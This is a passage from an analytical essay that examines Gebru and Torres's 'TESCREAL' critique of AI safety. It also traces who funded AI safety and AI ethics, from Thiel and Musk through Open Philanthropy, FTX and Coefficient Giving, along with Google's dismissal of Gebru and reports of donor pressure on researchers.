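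Gebru and Torres trace all seven ideologies to Anglo-American eugenics. Francis Galton, who coined the word in 1883, wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people fewer. California forcibly sterilised people on this reasoning from 1909 to 1979. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, took up the word "transhumanism" for the idea that humanity could transcend itself. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation, and Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics. They place the seven ideologies in this wave and argue that the prejudices of the first survive in it, for example in a preoccupation with IQ.

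Jaiswal lists eight current and former billionaires whom the paper names as subscribers to these ideologies or to their vision of the future. Six were already in Gebru's 2022 article for *Wired*. The other two are Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes slowing AI down. Gebru's earlier list was of people who paid to prevent an AI apocalypse, but the 2024 list also includes people who build AI and think the fear of it is harmful.

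Gebru and Torres treat utopia and apocalypse as "two sides of the same coin", so they can group AI safety's donors with AI builders. In the ideology they describe, an AGI with the right values would solve every problem and one with the wrong values would kill everyone, so the right people must build it first. They argue that this belief lets companies call themselves safety organisations while releasing unsafe products and gathering power.

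Gebru and Torres recommend giving up AGI and building systems for defined tasks, and Gebru repeats this advice in *Frugal AI*. Their example of a system too general to test is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised for summarising papers, solving mathematics problems and more. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. The case for building systems for defined tasks instead of AGI doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which cites Gebru and Torres, also opposes AGI as the field's goal.

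### How each author came to the argument

Gebru and Torres explained at an online event in 2023, while they were still writing the paper, that the acronym began as a way to save space. According to the transcript, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they could not mention Bostrom without listing his ties to transhumanism, the Extropians, effective altruism and longtermism, and they had the same problem with other people.

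Gebru had known about these ideas for over a decade. An acquaintance once told her about an effective altruism conference where Peter Thiel had given the keynote. The acquaintance said that even a tiny chance of a superintelligence killing everyone made AI the most important thing to work on, because so many people would live in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous, and she already disliked the movement's abstract way of deciding whom to help. But its members were on the fringe of her field, so she could avoid them. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, she was so angry that she wrote a letter about it to herself.

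Gebru went public with her criticism of AI safety after the money arrived. By then, she told Truthdig, effective altruists and their allies were at the forefront of the funding, and people in the field had to accept their thinking "because that's where the money comes from" or at least deal with them. She felt that they were "actually preventing me from doing my job". This is unusually direct evidence about the cause of one critic's hostility. Gebru disagreed with AI safety years before its funding affected her, but the funding turned her private opinion into a public campaign. However, she was recalling these events after she had already argued in *Wired* that money was the problem, which may have coloured her memory.

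Torres took almost the opposite route. They told *Mindplex*, a magazine, that they first encountered transhumanism as a critic in the mid-2000s. They then spent about ten years in the movement, much of it working on AI safety. Their break with AI safety was over ideas. At the *Truthdig* event they gave three reasons for leaving: they had begun to read scholars who weren't white men, they had found the philosophical case for longtermism weaker than they had hoped, and they had noticed that violent utopian movements often combined a vision of a perfect future with the belief that the ends justify the means. They mentioned billionaires only as people whose decisions might be shaped by weak arguments for longtermism.

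### Shared people and donors

There is good evidence that the same people appear again and again. Bostrom took part in the Extropian movement, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky was an Extropian and a singularitarian before he founded LessWrong. The most telling example involves DeepMind, which Google later bought. Globaia reports that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis won Thiel's investment at Thiel's mansion after the 2010 Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky's institute held those summits, so AI safety's oldest organisation helped bring together one of the first companies to pursue AGI and one of that company's first investors.

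These connections are between famous people, whom Gebru and Torres chose because they were connected. Showing that AI safety as a whole shares the builders' ideology would take different evidence, such as a survey of how many grant recipients hope for a posthuman future. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know how close they are to people who do.

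Chains of association can also lead to mistakes. Globaia's list of grants shows one from Open Philanthropy to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the note underneath, the grant actually went to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about AI and whose director advises xAI.

### Shared ideas

Torres argues that "doomers" such as Yudkowsky and accelerationists such as Andreessen are two schools of one movement. Both imagine people becoming digital, living for ever and colonising space, and they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's judgment that the visions of effective altruists and accelerationists are "more or less identical". Andreessen accepted the label, and his Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", as Torres (2023) noted in *The Acronym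 Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

The likeness is real, but it matters less than Torres suggests. Two people who want the same future are still opponents if one of them thinks AGI would kill everyone and tries to stop the other from building it. Whether AGI would kill everyone is AI safety's main question, so treating disagreement about it as a difference within one school overlooks most of what AI safety is about.

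The charge of eugenics combines two claims, one about attitudes and one about intellectual ancestry. Some of the evidence on attitudes is damning. In a 1996 email to an Extropian mailing list, Bostrom used a racial slur and wrote that white people were more intelligent than black people. He apologised in 2023, but Grba (2025) points out in *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, that he did not withdraw the central claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* also discusses raising human intelligence through genetic selection. Researchers whom such views would rank as inferior have reason to be hostile to AI safety, regardless of what they think about AI or who funds the field.

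Intellectual ancestry is weaker evidence. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, but AI ethics researchers who use it to measure bias are not continuing his work on eugenics. The EA Forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applied the same method to Gebru and Torres, tracing their talk of millenarian movements to Christian theology of the early and mid-20th century. Even if both histories are accurate, neither helps anyone judge whether AI could escape human control.

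### Did the ideology start the race to AGI?

Torres made the boldest version of the causal claim in May 2024, on a podcast published with a transcript in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). They said that the profit motive almost fully explains what most companies do, but explains half or less of what AI companies do. Torres argued that Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested because they expected to make money, but that DeepMind's founders had come earlier, from a movement that regarded superintelligence as the turning point of history. Without these ideologies, Torres concluded, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

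Fear of AI helped start new AI companies. Gebru described a cycle in which Musk, whenever he could not control the leading AGI project, warned of an apocalypse and then backed or founded another. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI followed in 2015. Musk signed the pause letter in 2023 and then started xAI. Gebru said he announced it the next day, but Globaia puts the gap at three months. The pattern holds even with the longer gap, and it supports her view that warnings about AGI can speed up its development.

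But the goal is older than the movement. The researchers who named the field in 1955 already proposed machines capable of the most advanced human thought. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains "AGI" as an attempt to return to that original aim after years of work on single tasks such as chess. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel, who later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, belongs to both histories. Most likely, people in the movement revived an old ambition and found the first money for it.

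It is hard to know whether others would have done the same somewhat later. The best test would be a well-funded laboratory, perhaps in China, whose founders had never encountered these ideas. But Hendrix suspected that Silicon Valley has also partly influenced China's vision of the future, so even that comparison might be flawed. The race's continuation is easier to explain, because ordinary profit-seeking is enough to sustain it once a product sells.

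### Replies to the argument

The fullest reply came from Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan grants that the concept is useful to outsiders. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice that both took voting and free speech for granted, and would need a name for what they shared. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely decide the future. But Brennan thinks Torres mistakes the shared premises of a conversation for shared beliefs. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

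Brennan also denies that safety advocates act on bizarre calculations about the far future. Philosophers debate whether a tiny chance of saving trillions of people could justify killing a few, but they mostly treat the question as a paradox to escape. People who work on AI risk generally expect advanced AI well before 2100. This can be true alongside what Gebru's acquaintance told her, though the two seem to conflict. When AGI seemed remote, advocates had to cite enormous numbers of future people to make a small chance matter, but people who expect AGI within years don't need that argument.

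Brennan's strongest point concerns policy. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would allow military strikes on countries that build dangerous AI. But Torres also wants a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Brennan cannot see how anyone would enforce it without threatening force. Since Torres and Yudkowsky both want the race to AGI to stop, disagreement about what to do with AI cannot explain Torres's hostility, though disagreement about what the future is for might.

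Brennan is less consistent about what the dispute is about. Halfway through, Brennan treats it as a disagreement about facts, in which anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and anyone who doesn't will worry about climate change. By the end, Brennan says it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like, and describes Torres's utopia as having no economic growth and not enough technology to keep premature babies alive. The first account fits most AI ethics critics better, while the second fits Torres, who has written that continued technological development makes a global catastrophe almost certain. Brennan concentrates on Torres's essays and says little about who founded and funded the AI companies, and so largely fails to answer the causal claim.

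Criticism has also come from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote an essay arguing that Gebru and Torres use a conspiracy theory to connect Silicon Valley with eugenics and right-wing politics. They were still asking what was wrong with the acronym in July 2025, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* "Conspiracy" is the wrong word for people who openly shared offices, mailing lists and donors. But the existence of left-wing transhumanists complicates the theory's link to right-wing politics.

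On the podcast with Hendrix, Torres answered that left-wing transhumanists had contributed little to the movement, and that its influence on AGI came from a more libertarian strain. Torres conceded that "there's maybe something to" the complaint that the left has no equally compelling vision of the future. The answer is reasonable, but if a transhumanist can be outside the movement, descent from eugenics is not what identifies its members, and libertarian politics and access to money explain membership better.

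Torres also said that harsh criticism of AI can be a way to secure its benefits, a milder position than the one in the essays Brennan quotes. Jenna Burrell, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Jacob Metcalf, declined to offer a rival utopia and preferred ordinary engineering for particular problems. The editors said that reviewers elsewhere had said some of the issue's papers were too negative or generalised too much about people, and that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Metcalf blamed those objections on pressure to avoid the subject of power. But overgeneralisation is Brennan's main complaint, and a sceptical reviewer might have made the paper harder to dismiss.

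### The argument in 2025 and 2026

The acronym became a standard part of the criticism of AI safety. In 2023, Bristow and colleagues listed it among the reasons AI ethics researchers gave for doubting the moral legitimacy of alignment work. In *TESCREAL*, a later entry for a reference work, Torres presents the ideologies as the root cause of the AGI race and includes pollution, stolen data and exploited workers among the race's consequences.

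Grba's survey, which appeared at a 2025 conference and online in February 2026, makes a related argument with a shorter list of ideologies. Its "techno-utopian complex" consists of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that creates the most well-being across all of time. Grba acknowledges that existential risk researchers disagree with one another, and borrows much of the criticism from two of them, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Grba also leaves open whether the field serves the AI industry "intentionally or coincidentally", which is more careful than claiming that the two share a purpose.

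Grba is less careful about AI itself. Grba objects that software pursuing a fixed goal would have no reason to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on software doing so, because under the instrumental convergence thesis a system would seek power as a means to whatever goal it already had.

Torres (2026) returned to the donors in September 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres calls the company "basically an EA organization", notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the first effective altruists, and predicts that the sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Much of the case against effective altruism concerns hypocrisy. Its leaders praised Sam Bankman-Fried's modest life while he owned a $35 million penthouse, and one of its charities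 bought an English country house for about $18.5 million.

These stories contain little about AI, but the prediction about shares could strengthen the original argument. In 2024 Gebru and Torres had to connect AI safety's donors to AI's builders mostly through beliefs and investments. If Anthropic's staff and early backers give their gains to safety groups, many donors will also be builders, though that would not show that the recipients share the donors' hopes. Torres also recalls that in 2019 a colleague at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research group, called effective altruism "the devil". Globaia lists that centre among longtermism's organisations, so the movement was less united than the acronym implies.

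The argument appeared in work on race in November 2026, when *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026, written with Serena Oduro) used Gebru and Torres's history to explain why AI safety gives so little attention to harms to Black people. On this account, the omission is "not an accident" because the field descends from eugenics. The paper's quotations from Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton suggest a simpler explanation, that people who expect human extinction rank every other harm below it. The omission is real under either explanation, and the people left out may not care much which one is correct.

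### Advocates who want nobody to build AGI

The argument fits Anthropic and OpenAI much better than it fits MIRI, which now wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development aimed at superintelligence until someone solves alignment. The argument's history fully applies to MIRI, since Yudkowsky was an Extropian, Thiel was an early donor, and the summits helped DeepMind. The shared vision may apply too, because a halt that ends when alignment is solved still allows a posthuman future. But in Torres's reference entry, the movement concludes that humanity should build AGI as quickly as possible, provided its makers can control it, and MIRI now campaigns against that conclusion. Silva and Oduro answer this difficulty by calling such demands "temporary", which fairly describes the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter but describes MIRI's position poorly.

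The theory is even worse at explaining why people outside the movement fear AGI. At the *Truthdig* event, Gebru said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had not been part of the bundle. She connected Hinton's alarm to his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Bengio's to a conversation with Tegmark, and she compared the whole thing to a secular religion. She may be right about who influenced them, but scientists often change their minds after talking to someone, and their reasons can still be good. If one conversation with a believer is enough to show that someone has adopted the ideology, nobody who comes to fear AGI could count as evidence against the theory.

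## Who paid for AI safety and who paid for AI ethics

Much of the money for both AI safety and AI ethics has come from technology fortunes. AI safety has relied on a few rich individuals, above all Dustin Moskovitz, while AI ethics has relied on technology companies and a wider group of foundations. Technology money alone therefore can't explain why people in AI ethics attacked AI safety. Two differences between the fields might explain it: how much of their money comes from a single source, and whether funders change what researchers study or say.

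### Thiel, Tallinn and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, was tiny until big donors arrived in 2006. *SIAI*, a 2011 post on LessWrong, examined the institute's tax filings from 2002 to 2009. In 2007, Peter Thiel gave the institute $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. The post's writer had expected many small donations from futurism enthusiasts, and admitted to having been wrong.

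In February 2011, Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff and published his notes. They said the institute had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. On those rough figures, Thiel supplied 36% to 50% of its income.

The institute also used Thiel as an endorser. When Karnofsky remarked that few impressive people explicitly backed the institute, its staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as their two biggest supporters. Karnofsky thought that researchers who might have judged the institute's arguments were mostly ignoring them. A critic could fairly say that the institute was relying on the approval of rich men in place of that of experts.

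But the belief came before the money. Eliezer Yudkowsky already feared smarter-than-human AI when the large donations began. According to the institute's staff, Tallinn spent several days looking around the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal to its ideas, and became a donor after finding none. Karnofsky told the staff he agreed the risk was real but doubted they were the right team to reduce it. He later helped found Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder. The donors chose researchers who shared their fear, and made that fear far more prominent than it would otherwise have been.

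Thiel had stopped funding MIRI, AI safety's oldest organisation, by the time Gebru listed him among the field's billionaires in 2022. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 over the institute's history and lists it as a past supporter, meaning it had given less than $500 in the previous five years. Open Philanthropy had given $15.9 million and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, $5.4 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* puts an anonymous Ethereum investor ahead of both.

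Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, continued to donate. Fortune (2020) reports that he and Elon Musk were early investors in DeepMind. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants that year. Asked why an Estonian spent so much of his money in America, he said that when he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it lived in the Bay Area, apart from a few people in Oxford. So some of AI safety's closeness to Silicon Valley existed before he started giving, and his money reinforced it.

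### Musk's grants, 2015

In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, which the institute announced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015). The pledge was more than five times what the whole field had spent in 2014. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) estimates that year's spending at $1.75 million, almost all of it at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Spending rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme. These estimates exclude work on near-term AI policy and include rough guesses about company salaries.

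Crawford was right in her 2016 essay that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars, but according to these figures, the funding was only in the single-digit millions a year.

Nearly 300 teams applied for Musk's money, and 37 projects received grants. Open Philanthropy, which watched the selection closely, thought there were more good proposals than Musk's $6 million for the first round could cover, so it added $1,186,000. Musk therefore paid for about 83% of the round. The winners included a MIRI project on superintelligent systems, a Carnegie Mellon project on getting AI systems to explain their decisions, a study of AI's economic effects, and work on keeping weapons under human control. AI ethics researchers would recognise several of these subjects as their own, but none of the examples in the announcement concerned discrimination, the harm Crawford cared about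 most.

Open Philanthropy also described how money affected what people told it. The Future of Life Institute was supposed to give its frank opinion of the proposals, but also hoped for a grant and had reason to praise them. Open Philanthropy concluded that there were fewer very strong proposals than the institute's information had implied, and that fundraising had sometimes got in the way of clear communication. This is a mild case, reported by the funder itself, but it shows that a grantee can slant its account without anyone asking it to.

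### Open Philanthropy, Buterin and FTX

Open Philanthropy named AI risk a priority in March 2015 and gradually replaced Musk as the main donor to AI safety, though the field was never its largest cause. By one count, AI safety received about 12% of the $2.8 billion that Open Philanthropy had given away since 2017, and the rest went to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave AI safety about $46 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Tallinn's main vehicle for donations, gave about $30 million.

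The largest single gift of the period came from Buterin, who gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021. That was more than 14 times what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. Press coverage of the institute's pause letter concentrated on Musk, though Buterin had given more than a hundred times as much as Musk's foundation gave in 2021. Buterin's gift was also unconditional, and the institute credits it on its *Finances* page with helping to guarantee its independence. A donor who gives an endowment without conditions gives up most of his power over the recipient, and Buterin could not have taken the money back if he had disliked the letter.

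Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, set up a charitable Future Fund in February 2022, and by August the fund had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects. This included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many recipients of grants from the three months before the bankruptcy had to return the money, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

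The collapse hurt AI safety's reputation just as ChatGPT brought the field to public attention. It also removed the only new donor who seemed rich enough to rival Moskovitz, which left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

### From millions to a billion, 2024 to 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by the executive who leads this work, says the total for 2026 should exceed $1 billion. In August 2026, the grantmaker committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

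Other funders are growing too. Manifund, a platform for funding AI safety projects, keeps a running list of them in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The November 2026 list includes an expected $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, although the foundation had not yet published its AI safety grants. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, had hoped to direct $200 million.

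The next wave of funding may come from Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* reports that the co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that employees have pledged shares, with the company matching donations. Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, or when. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment notice for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, counting investments as well as gifts.

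Donations from Anthropic's founders would change the kind of patronage as well as the amount. Several of the early donors also invested in AI companies, but they would have been rich anyway from Facebook, Skype or cryptocurrency. Anthropic's founders owe their wealth to selling the technology that their grantees would study, and they would lose money if those grantees persuaded governments to stop its development. The conflict of interest that critics alleged in 2022 will be much more obvious if the founders donate this money.

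Some funders have tried to avoid such conflicts. The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from Big Tech, and the Astralis Foundation, a European funder on Manifund's list, takes none from major AI companies or their employees. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate its shares to a malaria charity to keep its policy grants independent of any profit. Such rules would be pointless if the source of money never mattered, so the funders that adopt them accept part of the critics' case.

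### How much came from the largest donor

The table gives the largest donor's share in years where the figures allow an estimate. The rows measure different things, from one organisation's income to giving by a long list of funders, so they can't show a precise trend.

| Year | Money counted | Largest source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Singularity Institute's income | Peter Thiel | 36–50% |
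| 2015 | Future of Life Institute's first grant round | Elon Musk | 83% |
| 2023 | AI safety grants by three main funds | Open Philanthropy | 57% |
| 2025 | Funders on Manifund's list | Coefficient Giving | 72% |
| 2026 (expected) | Funders on Manifund's list | Coefficient Giving | 54% |
| 2017, AI ethics | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network | 37% each |

Manifund counts some money twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds another grantmaker, and it includes one Coefficient fund that covers more than AI. Using Coefficient's own 2025 total of $351 million would lower Coefficient's share only to 69%.

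A broader definition of AI safety would change the result more. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. But the same article says that Coefficient and its main donor supply "a concentrated share" of the money. The two estimates are probably based on different definitions of the field.

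A grantmaker's share of funding can also include money from several donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that more than $200 million of that year's giving, across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But Moskovitz has also started to give through other channels. For years, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was the obvious place to seek money that wasn't his. Manifund reports that he supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the fund's main round for 2026, and Tallinn supplied the rest.

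A few dozen people also decide much of what happens in the field, however many donors fund it. Coefficient Giving has sped up its work, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after the first conversation. According to the recruitment notice, a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

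### Technology companies and AI ethics

AI ethics has no obvious counterpart to Manifund's list, and much of its money goes to salaries at companies that don't publish them. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, an investigation for *Wired*, Simonite (2021) reports that companies such as Google sponsored conferences on fairness in AI, gave out grants and hired the field's best-known experts almost as soon as the research began. Simonite points out that it was unusual for people on company payrolls to be among a field's leaders, since independent experts distrust people who study pollution while on the payroll of a chemical or mining company. Crawford worked at Microsoft when she published her attack on superintelligence, and Gebru and Margaret Mitchell ran a team at Google.

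Many university AI researchers had also taken money from large technology companies. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla (2021) searched the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They looked for grants, awards or fellowships from 14 companies, including Google's owner Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook and OpenAI. They could not tell whether 52 of the researchers had received such money. Of the other 83, 58% (48 people) had received it at some point in their careers.

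The Abdallas then looked at a smaller group who had written about the ethics of AI, and again found that 58% had received company funding. By this measure, this group was no more independent of the industry than the people who built AI. When the Abdallas also counted jobs, internships and sabbaticals at the companies, 32 out of 33 had some financial tie.

The share of all 135 who had company money could be anywhere from 36% to 74%, depending on how many of the 52 unknown cases had it. The four universities are rich and close to industry, so they may not be typical. The study counts a student fellowship from years ago the same as a large current grant, and it shows how common the money was without measuring its effect. The Abdallas compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which paid for academic research to improve their image and find sympathetic experts. The comparison suggests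 that company money could influence scholars, but it doesn't prove that it influenced any particular one.

Technology money also funded part of some public research programmes. From 2019 the US National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on fairness in AI, and Amazon agreed to pay half. A few years later, it set up a $20 million programme on safe AI systems, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

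### Foundations and AI ethics

In early 2017, AI ethics received more philanthropic money in one announcement than AI safety had spent in the previous three years combined. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund began with $27 million for work at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic firm, each gave $10 million. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

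About three quarters of this fund came from two technology billionaires, and one of them, Hoffman, was also one of OpenAI's first backers. Critics opposed to technology money in general could have objected to this early example in their own field. AI Impacts mentioned MIT's $27 million while discussing a possible gap in AI safety's future funding, and noted that the exact plans for the money were still unspecified. It was not yet obvious to people in AI safety that the money belonged to a rival field.

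Older foundations became more important later. Gebru opened her own institute, DAIR, in December 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. Four of these fortunes came from cars, insurance, oil and finance, and the fifth, Mitch Kapor's, came from software. None of the five donors was known for building AI, so DAIR had a better claim to independence than Google's ethics team ever had.

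The funding gap between the two fields then widened. In about six months, the FTX Future Fund gave AI safety almost nine times DAIR's starting budget of a few million dollars. Gebru, who was trying to establish DAIR on that budget, considered AI safety misguided, and she wrote her article about effective altruism's billionaires the same year. The figures support her later complaint that effective altruists had come to dominate the funding.

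The foundations' largest response came in October 2025, when ten of them, led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, formed a coalition called Humanity AI. The coalition, which also includes Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Spread evenly, that is $100 million a year, which is large for AI ethics but only about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Some of the money will go to subjects outside both AI ethics and AI safety.

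AI ethics has never had one private donor who could keep most of the field going or let it shrink. Humanity AI can dominate any part of the field only if several foundations agree, and a researcher whom Ford turns down can apply to MacArthur.

### How Google forced out Timnit Gebru

Before Gebru wrote about effective altruism's donors, she had seen how a company could interfere with research it funded. In late November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, ordered her to retract *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* or remove her name and those of several colleagues from it. Google was already using a large language model in its search engine. The paper had passed the company's internal review, Simonite reports, and Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about the technology's possible downsides.

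Kacholia gave Gebru a week and sent Gebru's manager a list of the paper's supposed faults, with instructions to read it aloud but not hand it over. According to Gebru's notes, the list included the complaint that the paper was too bleak and the claim that Google had engineered its own models to avoid the problems. Gebru wrote a six-page reply without knowing who had made the criticisms. She then offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and set up a more open process. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once her team was stable. She also wrote to an email list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, accusing Google of "silencing marginalized voices".

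The next evening Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment immediately, citing the email to the list. Google maintains that Gebru resigned. Dean said the paper was not good enough and that its authors had not followed the approval process, but many AI researchers who read it found nothing remarkable in it. Thousands of Google employees and outside experts signed a letter of protest. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, who had searched her company email for evidence of discrimination, and accused her of taking confidential documents.

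In March 2021 the FAccT conference suspended its sponsorship from Google, and Luke Stark, a Canadian scholar of technology's social effects, turned down a $60,000 Google research award. Google had tried to remove its employees' names from a paper it disliked, so Stark and others in AI ethics no longer saw interference by sponsors as a theoretical danger.

Effective altruists had nothing to do with this. Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues had good reason to distrust research that AI companies pay for, and would have had it even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence. When OpenAI and Anthropic then presented themselves as companies devoted to safety, the claim must have sounded familiar to people who had worked on Google's ethics team.

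Distrust of companies also explains only part of the hostility. Simonite quotes what Gebru wrote as a graduate student, years before she joined Google: "I’m not worried about machines taking over the world." She was worried about groupthink, insularity and arrogance among AI researchers. Her experience at Google gave her a further reason to distrust people whose main claim she already rejected.

### Fear of donors inside AI safety

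The best-known complaint that donors restrict speech in AI safety came from two existential risk researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. In December 2021 they published a paper arguing that their field relied too heavily on one "techno-utopian" approach and needed more democratic ways of judging risk. In an accompanying EA Forum post, they called it the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and the published text was the 28th version.

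Cremer and Kemp wrote that some reviewers tried to stop their paper from being published, largely because they feared it would offend major funders. Senior scholars told them privately that people who criticised effective altruism's central figures could lose their grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked the pair for saying what they would not dare to write. Cremer and Kemp did not claim that any funder had threatened them, and they said they didn't know whether the fears were justified.

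Funders replied in the same discussion. One grantmaker promised that such criticism would not count against the two researchers or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of EA Funds said his organisation was interested in paying for critiques. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, offered to help fund more such work.

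Other readers criticized the paper itself. Some thought it tried to cover too much and made claims without enough argument. One objected that it treated Nick Bostrom's discussion of mass surveillance as a recommendation, when Bostrom had said only that a very dangerous world might require it. At least some of the resistance Cremer and Kemp met was probably ordinary disagreement, which can feel much like pressure when it comes from people who control jobs.

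The funders' assurances were probably sincere, but a scholar who wants a grant next year still has to guess what the grantmakers will think, and someone with only one likely funder has little chance of getting money elsewhere after a wrong guess. People will then censor themselves even if every grantmaker welcomes criticism. Concentrated funding can therefore influence scholars without any donor trying to, which is why the 72% in the table matters more than the money having come from Facebook.

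About ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, made the same complaint in early 2023. They published anonymously because they feared for their careers and grants. One of their examples was an essay entered in a 2022 contest for criticism of effective altruism. It warned about the conflicts of interest in taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The writer used a pseudonym for fear of the consequences, and the essay won nothing. FTX collapsed a few months later. Nobody had suppressed the essay, which anyone could read, but the incident suggests that people found it hardest to speak openly about the donors.

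There is now one clear case of an AI safety funder withdrawing money because of what someone said. In October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund cancelled a grant recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth over public statements it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The organisation that runs the fund's grant process had also said it did not want to support people who advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Many charities would do the same, and because the case concerns public conduct, it is not evidence that the fund punishes research findings.

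The most direct interference with research documented so far in either field came from Google, which ordered AI ethics researchers it employed to withdraw a paper. No one has documented an AI safety donor doing the same.

### Choosing the questions

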